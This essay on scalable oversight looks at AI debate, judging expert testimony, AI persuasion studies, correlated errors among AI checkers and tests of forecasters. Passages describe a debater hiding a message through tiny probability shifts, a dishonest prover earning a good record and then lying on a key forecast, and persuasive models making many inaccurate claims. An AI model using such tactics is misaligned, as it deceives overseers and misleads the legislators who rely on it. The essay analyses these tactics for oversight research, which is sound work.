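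Each method leaves out part of the real problem. Hiding a text makes finding evidence important. Recruiting non-experts works only for questions that experts have already settled, usually because somebody has found a convincing argument for the answer. A superhuman prover's most valuable conclusions might not have an argument that people can follow. Mathematics and programming problems can be hard enough, but Kenton and colleagues (2026) warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one in subjects without verifiable answers.

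Their own experiment shows why the answer key matters. In the version without a critic, anyone who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the training was going well.

Answer keys can also be wrong. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters to rate whether the official answer to each question was correct. Elasky and colleagues used debate transcripts to find places where a programming benchmark's tests did not match its instructions. This is a good use of debate, but it requires someone who can settle the matter by rereading the instructions.

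Even with a reliable answer key, high confidence requires many questions. Barnes had asked for evidence that debate gets the right answer almost every time. For a researcher to be 95 percent sure that a judge is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, the judge would have to answer about 300 independent questions without a mistake. The best human judges in these studies were wrong on about one in eight questions about a text hidden from them.

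An experiment about the minimum wage could easily include questions about payroll records or the output of a simulation. It would be much harder to include the question of how strongly employers respond to a mandated raise. Someone would have to put an elasticity in the answer key, either −0.25 or perhaps the weaker response that the Economic Policy Institute would prefer, and judges would then be scored on whether they agreed with that person's choice.

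## Judges who can be persuaded and checkers who share the same errors

A legislator who hears CBO and EPI disagree about how strongly employers respond to a minimum wage increase cannot look up who is right. Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts*, a paper on the philosophy of testimony, how a layperson in this position could have good reason to trust one expert over the other without first becoming an expert. The debate theorems mostly avoid his problem by assuming that the judge is right about small questions and that the opponent exposes errors.

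### Five kinds of evidence for a layperson

Goldman lists five things a layperson could go by: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

A layperson may see directly that an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion, but this is rare, because only an expert can assess many of the premises. Arguments can also help indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the layperson can infer that the first probably knows more, even without being able to check the answers. Goldman calls this inference a delicate matter, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

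Signs of bias are often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of reports funded by drug companies. He thinks track records may be the best evidence, since anyone can see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer said it would.

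Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and a layperson then learns that expert Y believes it too. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is true) / P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is false).

If checker X accepts 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, X's support raises the probability that a claim is true from 50 to 80 percent. Support from an equally good checker Y, working independently, raises it to 94 percent. But if Y agrees with X 95 percent of the time whether X is right or wrong, then once X has accepted a claim, Y is equally likely to accept it whether it is true or false, and the probability stays at 80 percent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose slavish followers, however many there are, add no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

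Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add something. One possible example is a follower who repeats everything a guru says but chose the guru carefully. That choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable, which is useful to a layperson who was unsure.

A broader objection is that using Goldman's list takes expertise. A legislator couldn't tell whether two economists reached the same elasticity independently without knowing which data and methods they share.

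Debate between two copies of one AI system is even harder to judge, because the judge can no longer use four of the five kinds of evidence to tell the debaters apart. Alice and Bob have the same credentials, track record, supporters and reward for winning, so the judge has only their arguments to compare. Goldman treats a better performance as indirect evidence of greater expertise, but that inference fails here because the copies are equally expert. If Alice answers every objection and Bob does not, either her side is true or it is easier to argue for.

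### How far AI systems can move opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. They used another model for most of this checking and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

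The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Giving lots of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

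The settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Across the study, 81 percent of claims were accurate. But when researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62 percent were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies. A typical conversation would therefore have included at least nine inaccurate claims. The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. They may be a by-product of making so many claims.

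Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled human persuaders who had money at stake. Three of their four experiments covered ten British policy proposals. Each participant had a text conversation with one persuader, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether it was a person or an AI system. The elite debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals themselves, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.

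| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. No human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI system increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to collect for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

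The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters, and their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

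Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up was only 0.05.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to help an auditor, who usually has to reach a verdict soon after hearing the argument.

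Warning the judge may not help much either. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 9.1 points even among people who knew beforehand that the system would try to persuade them, and the researchers could not detect any difference from the standard conversation. Only the version in which the system could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments did clearly worse. This persuasion moved people towards the truth, and a judge has to respond to evidence to be useful. But a judge may respond in the same way to false facts.

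All these participants were paid volunteers in short conversations, and most had no duty to be right about the topics they discussed. An audit office could take weeks and look things up, but its staff would also face arguments with far more than 37 claims.

### An opponent with the same skill

None of these persuasion experiments had a second AI system argue the other side, so they are closer to consultancy than to debate. If persuasion depended only on the number of claims, two equal debaters would leave the judge's view unchanged. That would protect judges who were already right but not help those who were wrong or undecided. Debate can do better only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

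In the COVID-19 experiment, mainstream judges were much less likely to abandon a right answer after a debate than after consultancy. However, the experiment used an older model and questions that scientists had already studied.

An opponent can also point out false claims, but this takes time. If Alice makes 25 claims and nine are false, Bob has to spend most of his turn on corrections, and the judge then has to decide whom to believe about each one. Protocols that narrow the dispute to a single step handle this much better, because the judge rules on only one claim however many Alice has made. Word limits also help, as they did in the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Judges can still be swayed, though, since the slowed-down AI systems moved opinions by nearly ten points, about as much as the coached debaters did.

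### Winning with accurate statements

A judge can reach the right verdict and still be misled about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater can prove it with many different pieces of accurate evidence. A debater who chooses evidence that hints at neglected maintenance can also suggest who is to blame, even though the debate is not about blame.

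Suppose Alice and Bob debate before legislators whether a 15-dollar minimum wage would eliminate more than a million jobs, and the true answer is yes. Alice gives the correct total and illustrates it with family restaurants and corner shops that would have to lay people off. Every figure is accurate, but large chains would account for most of the losses. Bob could have pointed this out, but it would not have helped him win the argument about the total. A month later, the legislators vote on whether to exempt small firms from the law, and they remember mostly struggling small firms from the debate.

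Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for the 2024 debate protocol in which Alice states a probability at every step. Bob estimates the same probabilities from samples, so he has to tolerate small differences. Alice can use this tolerance to send a hidden yes-or-no message by adding a small amount Δ to every probability for "yes" and subtracting it for "no".

K limits how sensitive the argument is to small changes, and d is 150K rounded up. Alice can shift each probability by any Δ below 1/(16d) with almost no effect on who wins. Over T steps, the information about the message in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the message is fully revealed. For K = 1, Alice can shift each probability by up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, and the message comes through after about six million steps, ignoring constant factors. That is a long argument for a person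 but a tiny fraction of the trillion-step simulation in earlier examples.

The proof is about what someone could work out from the transcript, not whether a judge's beliefs change. It also assumes that no step has a probability close to 0 or 1, since Alice could shift such a probability only slightly. The legislators and the small firms are a more worrying case in practice, but nobody has proved a theorem about them.

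Holland and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which lets Bob also object if Alice's probabilities lean in the same direction on average over the last W steps. This catches a constant shift of 1/(d√W) or more, while an honest Alice still wins at least 60 percent of the time. A longer window catches smaller shifts but gives the judge more to check. By the same formulas, ignoring constants, a trillion-step argument with K = 1 would need a window of more than 40 million steps to keep the message from getting through. The remedy also works only for numbers that lean one way. It would not stop Alice from choosing small restaurants as her examples, unless the rules rewarded Bob for showing that her examples were unrepresentative.

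### Mistakes that more judges cannot correct

Judges also make mistakes when nobody is trying to influence them. Geoffrey Irving's group at UK AISI distinguishes two kinds in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Random errors vary from person to person or from day to day, so asking more people averages them out. People tend to share systematic errors, and the only way to avoid them is to ask different questions.

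Suppose a study estimates that a higher minimum wage reduced employment, but the result is not statistically significant. A judge has to decide whether the study shows that no jobs were lost. It does not, because a small study can easily miss a real loss. If each judge has a 60 percent chance of getting this right, independently of the others, a majority of 101 judges will be right about 98 percent of the time. If 60 percent of people share the misconception, a majority of 101 judges will be right only about 2 percent of the time. Adding judges increases confidence in the majority's answer in both cases.

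*Dodging systematic human errors* suggests a protocol for when people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which. Before the debate, Bob chooses a set of questions, at most ε of the total, and may replace the human answers to them with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions that small. This is close to the stability requirement in other protocols, but it protects against the judge's errors as well as the debaters'.

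The hard part is choosing which questions to measure people's error rate on. People may be wrong about 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could steer towards strange questions that people nearly always get wrong. Measuring the error rate on the questions that come up in debates would avoid this, but then someone has to show that people are reliable on those questions.

A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that teams of experts could sometimes work out better answers with more time, or developers could raise ε until the protocol stopped being useful and then lower it a little. The second method finds roughly the largest ε at which the protocol is still useful, but the judges' errors may require a larger one.

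The same reader pointed out that Bob could reject every answer that matters to a particular question. For instance, if the total covers all of economics, questions about comparing counties after a minimum-wage increase might be less than 1 percent of it. Bob could replace all of those answers, leaving an honest Alice with no evidence. The protocol would still be sound, but it couldn't confirm anything about the minimum wage.

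### Checkers that make the same mistakes

An audit office that doubts its human judges might use AI models to check the prover. This adds more if the models make different mistakes, which is Goldman's point about agreement applied to AI.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Plain agreement is misleading, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. They therefore used a score of the form

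(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two models of that accuracy would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two models that each get 80 percent of four-option questions right should agree about 65 percent of the time. If they agree 85 percent of the time, their score is about 0.57. The actual measure also takes into account how much probability the models give to each option.

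Goel and colleagues found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. When models acted as judges, they also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce 33 percent agreement. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers.

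Shared mistakes can undo most of the benefit of a second opinion. In the table, a prover is wrong about 10 percent of yes-or-no claims, and the office accepts a claim only if the checker agrees:

| Checker | Wrong claims that pass | Right claims rejected | Share of accepted claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, unrelated mistakes | 10% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 90% accurate, shares half of the prover's mistakes | 50% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
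| 80% accurate, unrelated mistakes | 20% | 20% | 2.7% |
| A copy with identical mistakes | 100% | 0% | 10% |

The checker in the third row is less accurate than the one in the second row, but it catches many more of the prover's mistakes. It also rejects more sound claims, so an office that picked the checker with the fewest false alarms would choose the copy in the second row.

These measurements come from questions with known answers. Nobody can count shared mistakes about the minimum-wage elasticity this way, and models that learned economics from the same papers may well share the errors in them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems' research could be more correlated than people's because the systems share weights, data and training methods. It also argues that training concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice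 them. Both claims are plausible, but the paper supports them with arguments rather than measurements. The paper adds that debate and similar protocols have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share an error.

Debate is especially exposed to this problem because it deliberately uses copies of the same model. If training left both Alice and Bob treating the comparison between the two counties as fair, Bob won't challenge it and the judge will never hear about the warehouse. An office could have another company's model play Bob, which might expose some of these shared mistakes, but the office could then no longer be sure that Bob has all of Alice's knowledge.

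## Checking a forecaster by results and by consistency

An auditor who can't follow an argument can still check its author's track record, which Goldman thought might be a layperson's best evidence. But policy predictions are usually less definite than predictions of eclipses. If an AI system gives a 70 percent chance that a higher minimum wage will reduce teenage employment in Ohio next year, neither a rise nor a fall in employment would prove the forecast wrong, so the auditor has to score many such forecasts together.

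### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability it gives. Even a forecaster who knows very little can be calibrated. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100 percent before each rainy day and 0 percent before each dry one, while another says 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

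The Brier score, the same average squared error as in the COVID-19 debates, does tell them apart. The first forecaster scores a perfect 0 and the second scores 0.25. Foster and Hart explain the difference by splitting the score in two:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

To calculate the parts, the auditor groups the days by forecast. The calibration score is the average squared difference between each forecast and the fraction of days in that group when it rained. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups, so it is low if the forecaster has separated wet days from dry ones. The forecaster who always says 50 percent has a calibration score of 0 and a refinement score of 0.25. Someone who said 75 percent before every rainy day and 25 percent before every dry one would have a refinement score of 0 and a calibration score of 1/16. An auditor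 could correct that person's forecasts by reading 75 as 100 and 25 as 0, but relabelling could not make a constant forecast of 50 percent informative. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

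p(1 − p) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest when q equals p. A score based on the plain difference, without squaring, would not work. A forecaster who believed 70 percent would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for saying 100 percent, so it would pay to exaggerate.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose two AI systems forecast many events that each have a true chance of 70 percent. One says 70 percent every time and the other says 60. Their Brier scores on a single question are:

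| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Says 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Lead of the better forecaster | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.01 |

The better forecaster leads by an average of 0.01 per question, but the lead on any one question has a standard deviation of about 0.092. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.092/√n, so a lead of 0.01 equals two standard errors when n is about 340.

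Even with 340 questions, an auditor often couldn't tell which forecaster was better, because the measured lead would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. The auditor would need about 680 questions for an 80 percent chance of seeing a lead that large. After ten questions, the worse forecaster would be ahead 35 percent of the time.

Suppose one forecaster always gives the true chance p and another is always off by d. It takes 16p(1 − p)/d² questions to separate their scores by two standard errors. When p is 70 percent, that means 84 questions for an error of 20 percentage points and more than 1,300 for an error of 5 points.

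There aren't that many ten-year policy predictions to score. CBO's 2019 estimate never had an outcome to score. An audit office that received ten scorable ten-year predictions every year would need 34 years to collect 340 of them and another ten for the last ones to come due. By then, the developer would have replaced the AI system many times. The predictions also would not be independent, since one recession could upset all of them. By the formula for correlated studies, if the leads on different questions had a correlation of 0.01, no number of questions would provide more evidence than 100 independent ones.

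In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records), to forecast long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 near-term questions that could be scored by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But the comparison could easily have missed a sizeable difference in skill, because with 38 questions like the ones in the table, a forecaster would have to be off by about 30 points for the expected gap to reach two standard errors.

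### Passing a test without knowing anything

The forecasters discussed so far have been trying to be right, but a forecaster might only want to pass the test. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, if it can choose its forecasts partly at random.

The forecaster has to randomize because an opponent who controlled the weather and could predict each forecast could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50 percent and keep things dry otherwise, which would make the forecaster's record terrible. A random forecaster looks for two neighbouring numbers where its record errs in opposite directions. For example, it may have rained too often on "40 percent" days and not often enough on "41 percent" days. The forecaster then chooses between 40 and 41 at random, with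 odds that make the expected changes in the two errors almost cancel out whether it rains or not. Such a pair nearly always exists, because it can't rain too rarely on "0 percent" days or too often on "100 percent" days.

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that the problem extends beyond calibration to other tests. Suppose a test reaches a verdict in finite time and, at least 95 percent of the time, passes a forecaster who knows the true chances. Then a forecaster who knows nothing also has a way to pass it 95 percent of the time, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

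In the proof, the forecaster plays a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes. If the opponent had to reveal its odds for each sequence of outcomes first, the forecaster could pass the test by announcing those odds, since they would be the true ones. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, implies that it doesn't matter who reveals their odds first. The forecaster can therefore go first, with a random mixture of forecasts that passes whatever the opponent does.

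*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose an audit office asks about 20 yes-or-no outcomes, which can turn out in about a million possible sequences. Its benchmark gives each sequence the same probability, and a forecaster passes by giving the actual sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, call it impossible, and spread that sequence's probability over the others. It then beats the benchmark on every sequence except the one it picked, so its chance of failing is less than one in a million.

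If the office required forecasters to beat the benchmark by a wide margin, an expert who correctly said that the outcomes were like fair coin tosses would fail. Requiring a low Brier score has the same drawback, because nobody can expect to do better than 0.25 on fair coin tosses. Any test that passes every expert who correctly says that something is unpredictable will also pass some people who say so out of ignorance.

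Ordinary tests of a forecaster compare only the forecasts actually made with what happened. Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can manipulate practically any such test, even if it uses unlimited data.

Pomatto shows that testing can work if everybody agrees in advance on what kinds of process might be producing the outcomes. Suppose everyone agrees that restaurants close independently of one another, each with the same fixed but unknown chance. A forecaster then has to give one number for all the restaurants, whether or not it knows the true chance. If it is guessing, the closures will probably show that its number is wrong.

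Even a modest relaxation of the rule can make the test fail. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) lets forecasters use any theory in which the order of the outcomes doesn't matter. That includes the forecasts of someone who starts out ignorant and learns the chance of closure from the closures themselves, and no finite amount of data can then screen out ignorant forecasters. Economists would have trouble agreeing on even this looser rule for employment, because businesses that close this year affect the ones still open next year.

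### Rival forecasters and limited computers

A second forecaster changes the result. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that if one of two experts knows the true chances, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. The basic idea is to compare the probabilities the two experts gave to the outcomes that occurred. If Alice knows the true chances, Bob's probability for the whole sequence of outcomes, divided by hers, averages at most 1. So there is at most a 5 percent chance that his is at least 20 times hers. Bob's probability might stay close to Alice's if he makes almost the same forecasts, but then his forecasts are nearly as useful as hers.

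Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, instead check whether each expert is calibrated given what the others said. In the place where it rains every second day, the forecaster who always says 50 percent passes an ordinary calibration test. But it always rains when the rival says 100 percent, so "50 percent" was badly wrong on those days. A true expert is guaranteed to pass this test whatever the others do, and false experts fail except under a small set of possible true distributions. Even if the panel has no true expert, a similar test can stop several false experts from all manipulating it at once, though it will also fail some true experts.

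Debate and refereed delegation also depend on an honest rival. Comparing forecasters has an advantage over judging a debate, because the auditor doesn't have to understand how either forecaster reached its numbers, but the auditor does have to wait for the outcomes. As in debate, comparing two copies of one model would not expose the errors they share. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's guarantee applies only if someone knows the true chances, and nobody knows them in the case of the minimum wage.

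Another way around Sandroni's theorem is to ask how much computing the ignorant forecaster needs. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes tests that an ignorant forecaster would find very hard to pass. In one, the outcomes are bits that may spell out a large number followed by its prime factors. A forecaster fails only if the correct factors appear after it gave them a tiny chance. One that knows the true chances seldom fails, because outcomes with a tiny chance seldom happen. But an ignorant forecaster could be sure of passing only by giving the correct factors a reasonable chance for every number, and anyone could then use its forecasts to factor large numbers. Another test uses transcripts of interactive proofs, and an ignorant forecaster that could pass it could also act as the prover for any problem in PSPACE.

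Sandroni's theorem seems more relevant to an auditor than Fortnow and Vohra suggest. Their results lead them to suggest that it has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms, but their proofs require outcomes with a complicated structure, such as one involving prime factors, which employment statistics don't have. An ignorant forecaster can still pass a calibration test with little computation. Fortnow and Vohra also prove that a forecaster can't fool certain tests that use somewhat more computation than it does, but a weak auditor could not run such a test on a stronger prover.

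### Probabilities that have to fit together

Consistency checks don't require known outcomes. In 2023 Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed them for cases where people can't tell whether an AI system's answers are right but can tell whether they contradict each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea for forecasts. In one of its examples, a system gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60 percent chance of winning the same presidential election. A forecaster who believed this would pay 60 cents each for two tickets, one worth a dollar if the Democrats win and the other worth a dollar if the Republicans win. The tickets cost 1.20 dollars together and pay out at most one dollar, so the forecaster would lose at least 20 cents whoever won.

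The checks on conditional probabilities are more useful for policy. Suppose an AI system gives a 20 percent chance that Congress will pass a 15-dollar minimum wage. It says that teenage employment has a 60 percent chance of falling if the law passes and a 25 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a fall then has to be

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.32.

If the system's direct estimate is 45 percent, at least one of its four numbers is wrong. The auditor can find this out in a minute without knowing any economics, but can't tell which number to correct.

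Some inconsistency is normal, since the same model may output 48 percent once and 50 percent the next time. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure the size of a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it under standard market rules. Forecasts of 50 percent for an event and 60 percent for its opposite score about 0.01, which they treat as a failure. The election example scores about 0.04. Forecasts of 89 percent and 1 percent also miss the correct total by ten points, but they score nearly 0.06 because small differences matter more near 0 and 100 percent.

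The researchers tested models such as GPT-4o on questions that had resolved in 2024, and the more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, but others provided little information. They also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which should eventually show whether the pattern holds over longer periods. Newer systems make fewer elementary mistakes. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that these systems now account for the fact that probabilities add up to 100 percent but still sometimes misapply probability.

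Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used in the adjustment, but they did not improve on other checks or become more accurate. So if developers train their systems to pass consistency checks, good results on those checks may stop being evidence of skill.

A dishonest prover could exploit this. It could build an economic model in which a higher minimum wage never reduces employment, and take all its answers from that model. The answers would be perfectly consistent with one another and still be wrong. Consistency checks make lying harder, as cross-examination does in a debate, because separate copies of the prover would have to stick to the same false model through thousands of questions. Some of those questions could be about facts the auditor can look up.

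### AI forecasters against the best people

Until 2026 the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI systems. The forecasting website Metaculus compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same questions in each quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's analyses, the professionals won all four comparisons, though one margin was not statistically significant. They were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026.

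In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. ForecastBench combines dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics, with market questions, which come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

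Systems described as "indistinguishable" from the superforecasters may still differ from them in accuracy. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap like the one measured would still appear about 41 percent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, that figure was about 15 percent, so they may well be somewhat worse. The superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned a new round with them for the autumn.

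Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters in the 2024 round had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. It also pointed out that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model could see. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but an independent analysis, *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), gives some support to its worry that models copy the market. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, none had clearly beaten the market price that came with each question, once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A legislator usually has no market price to consult, so a system that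 mostly follows the market might be much less useful for judging a new law.

On 5 September, for the first time, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it.

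The tournament was open to anyone, so its human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. A few weeks before the final result, *Telling the Future* called such tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". But AI systems took three of the top five places, which is hard to dismiss as luck. By late 2026, the best AI systems seem to be about as good as top human forecasters at short-range questions about public events, though it is less clear that they are better.

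### From four months to ten years

Governments have begun to buy these forecasts. Mantic, a start-up that makes an AI forecaster, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But the Metaculus Cup covers events within about four months, while a legislator deciding on a minimum wage wants to know what would happen over ten years with and without the law.

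Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they were waiting for a new benchmark to measure this. Records of conditional forecasts also grow slowly, because nobody can score a forecast of what will happen if a law passes unless the law passes.

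An accurate conditional forecast can mislead a legislator. If Congress is more likely to raise the minimum wage during a boom, employment may well rise in the years when the law passes, even if the law itself reduces employment. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI system could separate the two effects by making forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and changing only the law. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing such skills in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. In a real economy, nobody observes what would have happened under a different law, so researchers cannot easily find out whether a system that does well in Freeciv would also do well there.

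There is little evidence about long-range skill either. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, but that advantage may not extend to ten-year predictions. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks that people still have an edge over periods of years, although AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this properly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that most of ForecastBench's resolved questions are those with the shortest horizons. Some subjects may not be predictable ten years ahead at all. Weather forecasts become useless beyond about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, and if employment has a similar limit at five years, the best possible ten-year employment forecast is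 a very wide range.

Forecasters with excellent records can also fail in a particular field. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the million-dollar mathematics problems that year, and OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. One miss like this proves little, but years of misses in the same direction suggest that the usual method doesn't work well for AI. That method starts from how often similar things happened in the past and adjusts a little. A ten-year forecast about the minimum wage could go wrong for the same reason, because it depends partly on how quickly restaurants and shops automate.

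A dishonest prover could also answer every short-term question truthfully, build up an excellent record, and then lie about the one ten-year forecast it cared about. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only if it cares about its score, and the developer might retire the system before that forecast is scored.

An auditor could shorten the wait by asking what the ten-year analysis implies for next year. If some states and cities raise their own minimum wages, the AI system could predict restaurant employment in several hundred counties, and the auditor could check those predictions against payroll records within months. If the system did badly, there would be little reason to trust its forecasts for the following nine years. Good results would show that it can predict how employers first react. But CBO made its elasticities stronger partly because employers respond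 more when they have time to adjust, and a year of payroll records cannot show whether CBO strengthened them by the right amount.

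## Why claims about a society's future resist checking

An AI system with an excellent short-term record could still be wrong about the next ten years, and an auditor might not find out even after those years have passed. Predictions about a society differ from computations in several ways, some of which matter more to an audit than others. If something makes prediction harder for everyone, an honest prover can say so and give a wide range. Anything that hinders the verifier more than the prover is more dangerous, because a dishonest prover can then choose a false claim that the verifier cannot tell from a true one.

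### The path not taken

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a law, but a randomised trial can estimate the law's average effect. Suppose coin tosses decide which of 1,000 restaurants must pay a higher minimum wage. The two groups should be alike except for chance differences, so the later difference in their average employment estimates the effect of the higher wage. The trial does not show what any one restaurant would have done under the other wage, but an auditor can check nearly every part of the trial, including the coin tosses.

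Without random assignment, a comparison mixes two things:

difference between the groups = effect of the law + difference that would have existed anyway.

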